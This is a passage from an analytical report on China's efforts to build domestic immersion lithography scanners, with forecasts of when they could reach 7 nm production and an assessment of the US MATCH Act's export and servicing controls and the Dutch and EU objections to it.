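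These reports probably all describe a single programme. Reuters found from corporate and recruitment records that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address, so adding the five machines to the 12 would count some of them twice. The higher number could be a raised target or could include prototypes, since the Financial Times says Yuliangsheng is developing several. None of the companies has confirmed the figures.

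The two descriptions of who leads are easier to reconcile, since a state company could assemble the machines while Huawei organises the suppliers and the first customers. *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026) describes Aishengna as coordinating limited production. Huawei invests in component suppliers, helps get the machines into fabs and tests them on its own lines. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, calls this "a project management role" and says the work requires coordinating thousands of vendors and customers.

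SMEE also has its own 28 nm immersion scanner. The AI Futures Project wrote in June 2026 that this machine existed mostly in statements and rumours. SMEE reportedly said at a trade fair earlier that year that the scanner was in the last stage of customer validation. In November, DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported that the company's latest chipmaking machines were moving into volume production. SMEE also makes much simpler machines than an immersion scanner, so this report doesn't establish that the 28 nm machine is ready.

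### The weak components

An immersion scanner has about a dozen major groups of components, and the Financial Times names the projection lens and the light source as two in which China lags.

The lens is the more serious problem. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Yuliangsheng uses Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss says it supplies only ASML, but industry insiders suggested that the lenses could come from the secondary market in China.

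The secondary market can supply enough immersion lenses for prototypes but probably not for a production line, since building 20 machines a year would take 20 lenses a year. A lens sold there most likely comes from an old scanner or a stock of spares, and few modern immersion scanners have ever gone out of use. If the lens comes from a scanner that was still working in China, the new machine doesn't enlarge the fleet.

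Huawei is funding an alternative to Zeiss. Its investment arm, Habo, and a second fund it backs have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a precision optics company that the crystal maker Castech spun out in 2022. The second fund paid about $15 million for 37 percent in 2023, which values the company at about $40 million, a small amount for a firm meant to replace Zeiss. Recruiting is another route. Wccftech's *Huawei Targets Chip Equipment Supplier Employees With 3x Salaries* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Zeiss employees have received offers of triple pay and that German domestic intelligence has become involved.

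Cymer and Gigaphoton dominate the market for light sources. The main Chinese developer is Beijing RSLaser, another Habo investment, which has supplied lasers for SMEE's older machines and reportedly for its 28 nm scanner too. Lin says a light source is easy to build but difficult to keep stable at high power. If RSLaser succeeds, its lasers might also replace worn-out ones in the imported scanners, where the light source wears out faster than most other parts. RSLaser would still have to make its lasers work with ASML's control system.

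Wafer stages are not on the newspaper's list, so Chinese ones may be adequate for 28 nm chips. They could still become a weakness at 7 nm, which needs much tighter overlay. Nobody has published an overlay figure for a Chinese immersion scanner.

No scanner can print without photoresist. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the resist that immersion scanners use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Most of the world's supply comes from Japan. China's ASML machines need the same resist, so a Japanese embargo would threaten them as well as Chinese-made scanners.

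SMEE claims that more than 90 percent of the key components in its machines are Chinese. That percentage is a poor measure of independence from foreign suppliers, because a scanner could exceed it and still need a foreign lens.

### Old ASML machines as a source of parts

China is also using parts from old machines in its attempt to build an EUV scanner. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a prototype in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers had finished it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

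Reuters' sources said the project salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others from ASML's suppliers on secondhand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Old lithography machines are not hard to find. Banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment, and Reuters found listings for older ASML machines sold at auction in China as recently as October 2025.

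A team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart and reassembles components from both EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and those who succeed get a bonus. This work could also help the immersion programme, though Reuters doesn't say how the two are connected.

Like the immersion scanner, the prototype is weak in its optics. It lags behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers have struggled to obtain optics like those from Zeiss. A state institute in Changchun got the light into the optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. The machine is also many times larger than ASML's. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first working prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips.

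Domestic toolmakers also learn from imported machines that are still running. An engineer at Naura, China's largest maker of chip equipment, told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers give local vendors the data and settings from their foreign machines to help them tune their own. Industry executives said that Chinese companies often buy foreign equipment solely to study how its parts fit together. But a stage or lens used in a prototype is not available to repair or upgrade another scanner.

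### A forecast from ASML's history

The most carefully explained public estimate of when domestic scanners could make 7 nm chips in volume is a June 2026 forecast that the AI Futures Project wrote with The Substrate, which published it. The forecast covers when domestic immersion scanners could be in large-scale commercial use at 7 nm, and domestic EUV scanners at 5 nm. A machine that makes a few working chips under controlled conditions doesn't meet either milestone.

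The forecast uses ASML's experience in two ways. The industry-level method takes the time the world's chip industry needed to get from early DUV machines to 7 nm production and adds it to a comparable date in China. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, 30 years after Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988 and 27 years after ASML shipped its first 248 nm machine in 1991. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032, and adding 27 years to the date of SMEE's first 248 nm machine, 2011, gives 2038.

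The product-level method matches the best Chinese machine to an older ASML one. The forecast treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as roughly equal to ASML's 2007 machines. After 2007, ASML took eight years to ship the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC took 11 years to start 7 nm production.

For EUV, the industry-level method runs from the 1997 research consortium to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. The product-level method compares the Shenzhen prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008.

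| Milestone | Method | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with immersion scanners | industry level | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| 7 nm with immersion scanners | product level | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| 5 nm with EUV scanners | industry level | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| 5 nm with EUV scanners | product level | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

The immersion dates cluster around 2035. The forecast presents them as base rates, meaning starting points to adjust for China's circumstances. The ranges come from choosing different start and end dates, so they don't show how likely an earlier or later result is. James's headline gives "by 2038" for the first viable 7 nm-capable Chinese scanner. The forecast applies that date to large-scale use, although it looks like the upper end of this range.

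China could develop lithography machines faster because it knows which designs worked for ASML, can hire people who built them, and has machines to take apart. Chinese hackers have targeted ASML's computer systems more than once. The third phase of China's national chip fund has $48 billion, and lithography is one of its priorities. AI could speed up simulation and the writing of control software, though much of the work would still have to wait for physical experiments. The AI Futures Project doesn't quantify any of these effects.

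Demand is another reason to expect Chinese toolmakers to improve their scanners faster than ASML did. No chipmaker was ready to make 7 nm chips in 2007, so ASML had no customer for a 7 nm scanner and could improve its machines in step with the industry. SMIC already has 7 nm processes and wants more scanners for them now.

On the other hand, ASML's suppliers were already among the best in the world, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel tested its machines. Chinese suppliers have much less experience. SMIC also has lower yields and less experience at 7 nm than TSMC, which makes it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step caused a bad wafer. Export controls on deposition, etch and measurement machines make the cause even harder to find.

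### What the July reports change

The reports of series production are evidence that Chinese companies can build and ship immersion scanners. They are weaker evidence that the machines can make 28 nm chips in a commercial fab, and no evidence that anyone uses them to make 7 nm chips in volume.

| Milestone | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A domestic immersion scanner in a customer's fab | reached |
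| Routine production of 28 nm chips | not reported; Yuliangsheng's target was 2027 at the earliest |
| Volume production of 7 nm chips | not reported; forecast for 2032 to 2038 |

The Financial Times reported in September that fabs were testing Yuliangsheng's machines on simpler chips than the AI processors the machines are ultimately meant to make. SMIC and others had bought some but still relied on ASML's scanners for production. In *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026), Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said it is very difficult to make commercially viable immersion scanners that run around the clock all year.

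The new reports barely change the dates in the forecast, which was already based on a commercial Yuliangsheng machine in 2027. The comparison was with ASML's NXT:1950i, which shipped in 2009. If the scanners delivered in 2026 are as good as the NXT:1950i, the same method gives 2032 to 2035, one year earlier than before.

The Chinese machines may not be that good. In September 2026 François-Xavier Bouvignies, an analyst at UBS, wrote that Chinese lithography seemed to be at a similar stage to ASML in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. The headline applies this to EUV, but the article is about lithography machines in general. The comparison fits, since ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004. With that as the starting point, the product-level method gives 2037 to 2040. The quality of the machines therefore affects the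 forecast much more than whether China builds five or 12 in 2026.

Overlay gives a rough measure of how much Chinese scanners still have to improve. Suppose a Chinese scanner matched the 2.5 nm that ASML announced for the NXT:1950i, and every critical exposure of a wafer took place on that same scanner. With process errors typical of a 7 nm process, on-product overlay would be 3.5 nm, which just meets ASML's target for 7 nm. If the scanner managed only 3 nm, as the NXT:1950i seems to have done in practice, on-product overlay would be 3.8 nm. SMIC's N+3 process needs about 2.4 nm. Even with the smaller process errors of a 5 nm process, the 2.5 nm scanner would achieve only 2.9 nm. Such a scanner could perhaps make chips on SMIC's older 7 nm-class processes, slowly and at a poor yield, but it would be a bad fit for the newest one.

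Chinese fabs' willingness to try domestic scanners has changed more. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its fab. The AI Futures Project considers adoption by fabs the most valuable sign of progress, because a toolmaker learns most from real wafers. By that measure, SMIC's purchases are better evidence of progress than another announcement from SMEE would be.

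### Why some forecasts are shorter

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030, along with EUV machines that would not yet be ready for commercial use. A group of Chinese academics and industry executives, including some from Naura and the memory maker YMTC, proposed that the five-year plan running to 2030 aim for stable production at 14 nm and trial operation of a 7 nm line with only Chinese equipment.

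These dates can fit the longer forecast, because a fully domestic scanner could exist in 2030 and still take several more years to reach volume production at 7 nm. The AI Futures Project reads the academics' target as implying large-scale commercial use in the early 2030s, which is within the project's own forecast range. Tom's Hardware gives 2030 as the earliest date for SMIC to use domestic scanners below 10 nm, and expects the 28 nm machine to need a significant redesign first.

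Other analysts give vaguer timelines. Bouvignies thinks the situation may change in two to five years, once Chinese companies make immersion scanners in quantity and chipmakers use them for real production. Lin expects the machines to take several years to approach ASML's productivity. Didier Scemama of Bank of America told Nikkei Asia that it could take 5, 10 or 15 years, and that the result probably wouldn't compete with ASML but would be "good enough for China".

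The best argument for the shorter forecasts is the growing use of other Chinese-made chipmaking equipment. Chinese machines accounted for about 35 percent of the equipment installed in Chinese fabs in 2025, up from about 25 percent a year earlier (Wang, 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). SMIC and CXMT both suffered significant yield losses from domestic equipment but continued their trials, Nikkei Asia reports. Fabs may be equally patient with scanners, especially if stricter controls leave them no alternative. But Chinese etch and deposition companies already had products that worked in production, whereas SMEE spent two decades on DUV machines with almost no sales.

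A domestic scanner in regular 28 nm production before 2030 is therefore plausible. Volume production at 7 nm before 2030 would require Chinese companies to do in about three years what took ASML and TSMC at least six.

### Twenty machines a year

Planned Chinese output is small beside ASML's. Tom's Hardware contrasts five domestic machines a year with ASML's 130. The other reported targets give these comparisons:

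| Chinese immersion scanners per year | Share of ASML's 131 in 2025 | Share of the 90 or so that China bought in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (2026, July reports) | 4% | 6% |
| 12 (2026, Financial Times) | 9% | 13% |
| 20 (2027) | 15% | 22% |

If China made 20 immersion scanners a year, it would need more than 17 years to match the number it has now, even if every machine were as good as an imported one. That output also wouldn't make up for the losses after a ban on servicing, since the fleet would lose about 33 scanners in the first year even in the most favourable case of the earlier model.

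Twenty Chinese machines look much more important when compared with the needs of advanced logic. If they took over 28 nm work and freed 20 of ASML's NXT:1980i scanners for 7 nm production, those scanners could expose between 28,000 and 60,000 advanced wafers a month on the earlier assumptions. The upper figure equals SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's entire advanced capacity in 2026. If the Chinese machines worked at half the speed of the ASML scanners, they would free only ten, enough for 14,000 to 30,000 wafers a month.

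This exchange works only between fabs or production lines. A less precise scanner could do little of the work on a single 7 nm wafer, because about 35 of the wafer's 40 immersion exposures are for critical layers. Using the released ASML machines for advanced chips would require moving them to an advanced fab or converting the fab they are in. The shortages of other equipment and of memory would remain.

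The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have some time to wait for domestic machines. They have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion, according to The Next Web. That supply would last until about 2029. CXMT is also among the first customers for the Chinese machines, so it can test them while it still has ASML scanners in reserve.

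## What would close the route, and what are the objections?

Until Chinese scanners can print the critical layers of a 7 nm chip, China's fabs will need machines, parts and engineers from abroad. Foreign governments could cut off more of that supply. Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute want Congress to adopt three measures together: export limits based on what a scanner can do, a presumption against sales anywhere in China, and an end to servicing capable machines already there. They would add controls on components later. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, contains versions of most of these measures.

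### Limits based on capability

A capability limit restricts a machine based on its measured performance, whatever the buyer plans to do with it. Fedasiuk and Torres suggest lens aperture, overlay, wavelength and immersion as measures. Under such a limit, officials would no longer have to judge a buyer's declared purpose or prove that an exporter knew a scanner would end up making 7 nm chips.

The Dutch licensing list already sorts scanners by resolution and overlay, so the effect of the proposal depends on where the limits are set. Fedasiuk and Torres say they would stop only immersion scanners suited to advanced chips, but an overlay limit would not easily separate these from the rest. The Dutch list's overlay limit is 2.40 nm, yet a scanner with an overlay of 2.5 nm can just meet ASML's target for 7 nm processes if each wafer stays on the same machine. Owners can also improve a scanner's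 overlay after buying it.

Upgrades don't change resolution, so an export limit based on resolution alone would be harder to evade. But it would cover every immersion scanner, including those that print 28 nm chips for cars and appliances.

### A presumption of denial for all of China

Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence by default unless the exporter persuades them otherwise. If the presumption covered all of China, whether a fab was on a US list would no longer matter. Companies such as SwaySure, which bought equipment freely until the US listed it in December 2024, would have faced refusal from the start. A buyer would also gain nothing by ordering a scanner for an older fab and moving it later.

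The measure would not affect the roughly 350 immersion scanners already operating in China, or any in storage. The MATCH Act also exempts existing factories whose owners are based outside China and the other countries it targets. Korean memory makers' plants in China could therefore still buy scanners, but would need a licence to resell one to a Chinese company.

### Components and other process tools

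China could respond to a ban on complete scanners by buying the parts separately through other countries. Fedasiuk and Torres acknowledge this risk but argue that controls should cover complete machines first, because assembling a scanner from parts is much harder than buying one. Controls on parts would mainly slow Chinese toolmakers, which still struggle with lenses and light sources.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's version of the MATCH Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026) would require officials to consider controls on deep ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place with an electric field. It would also treat the factories of every Chinese chip equipment maker as restricted facilities, so suppliers could not send them US or allied parts. These controls would do little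 about the Zeiss lenses that toolmakers reportedly find on China's secondary market.

Other process tools offer another way to limit output, because multipatterning needs more deposition, etch and measurement machines for each wafer. The bill as first introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), names three kinds:

- tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that run through stacked memory dies
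- cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep, narrow holes for flash memory
- cobalt deposition tools, which fill very small contacts and wires in logic chips.

The first kind could affect Huawei's output sooner than a scanner ban would, because high-bandwidth memory limits its production of AI processors more than lithography does. But China could replace these tools more easily than scanners, since its companies already sell competing etch and deposition machines.

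### Limits on service

Ending service is the only one of these measures that would directly reduce what China's existing scanners can do. The House text defines servicing as in-person or remote work, including repair, calibration, software updates, training and process advice. Fedasiuk and Torres would base the limits on the machine's specifications, so fabs that aren't on a restricted list would also lose service.

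A ban would remove ASML's engineers, but not the spare parts already in circulation or the independent engineers who reportedly work on the company's scanners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, but gives no calculation for this.

### How US law can reach a Dutch machine

US export law covers goods made abroad in two main ways. The first is based on the US parts they contain. In 2023, the US claimed authority on this basis over any NXT:1980i with a US part. The second is the foreign direct product rule, which can cover a product with no US parts. It applies if the product comes directly from US technology or software, or from a plant or major piece of equipment that does. The US used this rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

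Fedasiuk and Torres would extend the foreign direct product rule to allied lithography machines as a last resort, citing the light sources that Cymer makes in California. A scanner with a US-made light source already falls under US authority because of its US content. The rule would matter more if ASML removed the US parts from its scanners, for example by switching to lasers from Gigaphoton of Japan.

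The MATCH Act would go further by covering foreign products that contain a chip "presumptively" designed or made with US technology. Since chip designers everywhere rely on US software, that probably includes any modern scanner. The bill would also let officials restrict what essential components are used for. For instance, they could forbid Cymer to supply light sources for scanners bound for China, without claiming authority over the whole machine.

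The US foreign direct product rule of December 2024 already applies broadly to equipment made abroad, but it exempts allies such as the Netherlands and Japan. The House committee's text lists removing such exemptions as one way to pressure an ally. ASML could hardly ignore a US order, because it has factories, suppliers and customers in the United States.

### The MATCH Act

MATCH stands for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026 with members of both parties. The Senate version, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), is dated 13 April and also has sponsors from both parties, including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. All three texts set out the same procedure:

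1. US officials list the equipment and the Chinese facilities that need controls.
2. They ask the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries to adopt matching rules.
3. When a deadline passes, they report to Congress which countries have done so.
4. The Commerce Department extends US controls to equipment from the countries that have not.
5. It can lift those controls once a country aligns, but must restore them if the country later weakens its rules.

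The texts differ in how much time they allow and how strictly they treat servicing:

| | House bill as introduced | House committee version | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Licences for new machines | refuse | presume refusal | refuse |
| Licences for servicing | refuse | required, but no stated policy of refusal | refuse |
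| Chinese companies named | 15 | none | 5 |

The most important difference is over servicing. Under the House committee's version, ASML would need a US or allied licence to maintain scanners, and the Dutch government could presumably keep granting one. One clause requires officials to certify that they review these applications "under the same standard". That could mean a presumption of refusal, as for exports, or only that the US and its allies treat applications alike. The Senate bill would clearly require the licences to be refused.

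The House bill as introduced covers all immersion scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The committee's version instead refers to entries in the US control list and drops one condition from the entry for older scanners, apparently the one on overlay, so it would still cover every immersion scanner. Both versions would expire after five years.

The five Chinese companies in the Senate bill are SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. The original House bill adds ten equipment makers, including SMEE and Naura. These names appear in a statement of Congress's opinion, which has no legal force of its own. The binding definitions in the original House bill cover facilities that certain Chinese companies own or have ever owned, and those of their partners in joint ventures or research. This would have made it harder for Huawei to buy through affiliated fabs. The committee's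 narrower text covers facilities that make advanced chips, those of Chinese toolmakers, and, by reference to an earlier law, those of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC.

The bill also has a commercial purpose. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says the bill's stated goal is to close gaps that leave US producers at a disadvantage. Between 2022 and 2024, restricted Chinese companies shifted spending from US suppliers to ASML and Tokyo Electron, which is good evidence that US controls work poorly when allies don't share them.

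A second purpose, which Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* emphasises, is to limit the Commerce Department's discretion. By late 2025, a trade truce with China had left the department's planned rules on servicing in doubt. A law would be harder to give up in negotiations than those rules.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Congressional leaders later attached it to the annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

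The act's place in the defence bill still seemed uncertain a few days later. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the act was too broad and might want to delay it until the new year. But Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the negotiated text a senior House Republican released on 8 December includes the act.

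Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the negotiators had softened the act but that it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. The text also presses allies to stop maintaining tools at Chinese fabs, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). On 9 December the defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee, with final votes in both chambers to follow.

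Even if the bill passes, Chinese companies will have time to buy more scanners. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, a 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and a 240-day deadline on 28 August. If China buys between a third and a half of ASML's immersion scanners, as assumed earlier for 2025 and 2026, it would get 18 to 27 more in 150 days or 29 to 43 in 240 days.

China might buy faster than that, as it did when the rules tightened in 2023 and 2024. The Dutch government could prevent another rush by refusing licences during the waiting period, but it opposes the bill.

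### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch foreign ministry has called the bill's reach into Dutch exports "unacceptable", IO+ reported in November. The ministry argues that each country must decide its own export controls, and prefers to judge licences case by case. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Rob Jetten said on 4 December that his cabinet would write to Congress, following a letter from the Dutch parliament. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December to try to stop the bill.

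The European Commission also objects. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on each other.

Consultation has produced controls before, but slowly. The Dutch government began licensing exports of the best immersion scanners about eleven months after the US rules of October 2022, and took over licensing of the 1970i and 1980i about eleven months after the US restricted them. The MATCH Act would allow five to eight months, before any extension, for a broader set of controls.

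Dutch critics also see a double standard, because the US has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to McGuire, which would partly address this objection.

### What ASML could lose

By IO+'s figures, China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025 and about a fifth in 2026. The effect of the MATCH Act depends on whether it ends sales, servicing or both. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts ASML's service revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion and total Chinese sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

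IO+ also reports a warning from ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, that a full servicing ban would cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. Losing service revenue alone can't account for that, since the $1.5 billion in service revenue is only about 4 percent of ASML's total. The figure more plausibly refers to a ban on both immersion sales and servicing, because it matches Bank of America's estimate for that scenario.

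### The risk of Chinese retaliation

Beijing denounced the chip bills as a threat to global supply chains when they were added to the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China could further restrict exports of critical raw materials, as IO+ expects, and could also put pressure on ASML's own supply chain. The Next Web reports that the Chinese crystal maker Castech, whose spin-off is trying to replace Zeiss, has said it supplies ASML.

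IO+ reports that under decrees China issued in 2026, a foreign company could also face severe punishment for dropping a contract to comply with another country's sanctions. ASML might then have to break either US or Chinese law. A service ban would probably create this conflict sooner than a sales ban, because ASML already has service agreements with Chinese fabs but can decline new orders.

### Would a ban speed up Chinese toolmaking?

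Critics of a ban also argue that it would give Chinese toolmakers the customers they lack. Lin Qingyuan, the Bernstein analyst, says that if restrictions push Chinese fabs to work with local scanner makers, they could improve "much faster than expected". A fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to accept the lost yield that comes with an unproven machine, but it would have to if ASML could no longer sell to it.

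The earlier controls offer some support for this. Chinese fabs were reportedly unwilling even to switch on a domestic scanner in 2023, but SMIC was testing one by 2025, after its advanced fabs had lost open access to ASML's machines. Other Chinese chipmaking equipment also gained market share at home as the US tightened its rules on foreign tools. But China was also subsidising its toolmakers heavily then, so the controls were probably only part of the cause.

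@lithos_graphein makes the stronger claim that letting China buy some immersion scanners "forever blocks" any competitor from the market. The article's main evidence is Nikon, which it says makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's and still can't get them into advanced fabs. SMEE also failed to sell deep ultraviolet machines while Chinese fabs could buy freely from ASML, which fits the claim.

But "forever" goes too far. Yuliangsheng and Aishengna were founded in 2022 or 2023, when China was importing immersion scanners in growing numbers. By then, export controls were making SMIC a customer for Chinese toolmakers because it could not simply choose ASML. Nikon lost to ASML among buyers who had a choice, so its losses are a poor guide to what SMIC will buy. To shut Chinese toolmakers out again, governments would have to let SMIC's advanced fabs buy from ASML, and SMIC could then make more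 advanced chips.

The EUV ban is the closest precedent for a complete ban on immersion scanners. Six years after the EUV ban began, China's prototype had still not made a working chip, despite great effort by the government. The ban increased China's motivation to build its own machines much faster than its ability to do so. Immersion scanners are easier to build, and Chinese companies have already put some in customers' fabs, so the extra demand from a ban could help Chinese toolmakers more than it did with EUV.

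For the next year or two, though, production will probably limit Chinese toolmakers more than demand will. They plan about 20 immersion scanners in 2027, and SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are already in line for the first ones. New customers would help only once the toolmakers can build more machines than these three want. The House committee's version would also make it harder for the toolmakers to get foreign parts.

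Supporters of a ban reply that China will build its own industry anyway. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing will use ASML's machines to do so and eventually push the company out of the market. In the meantime, on the earlier assumptions, each imported NXT:1980i adds enough capacity to expose 1,400 to 3,000 advanced wafers a month. If China buys a third to a half of ASML's immersion scanners, it gains 44 to 65 a year, at least twice the number its own toolmakers plan for 2027.

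Few of those scanners would increase AI chip output immediately, because China already has far more immersion scanners than its advanced logic lines use, and memory supply limits Huawei's output. CXMT and YMTC reportedly hold enough ASML machines to expand until about 2029. A sales ban would therefore matter mainly after that, when China wants many more scanners to make memory and to meet its 2030 target of 600,000 advanced wafers a month.

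How long the ban stayed effective would depend on Chinese toolmakers. The AI Futures Project forecasts that domestic scanners will start making 7 nm chips in volume between 2032 and 2038, which leaves three to nine years in which China could not easily replace the missing imports. If the ban caused domestic scanners to arrive three years sooner, this period would shrink to between zero and six years.
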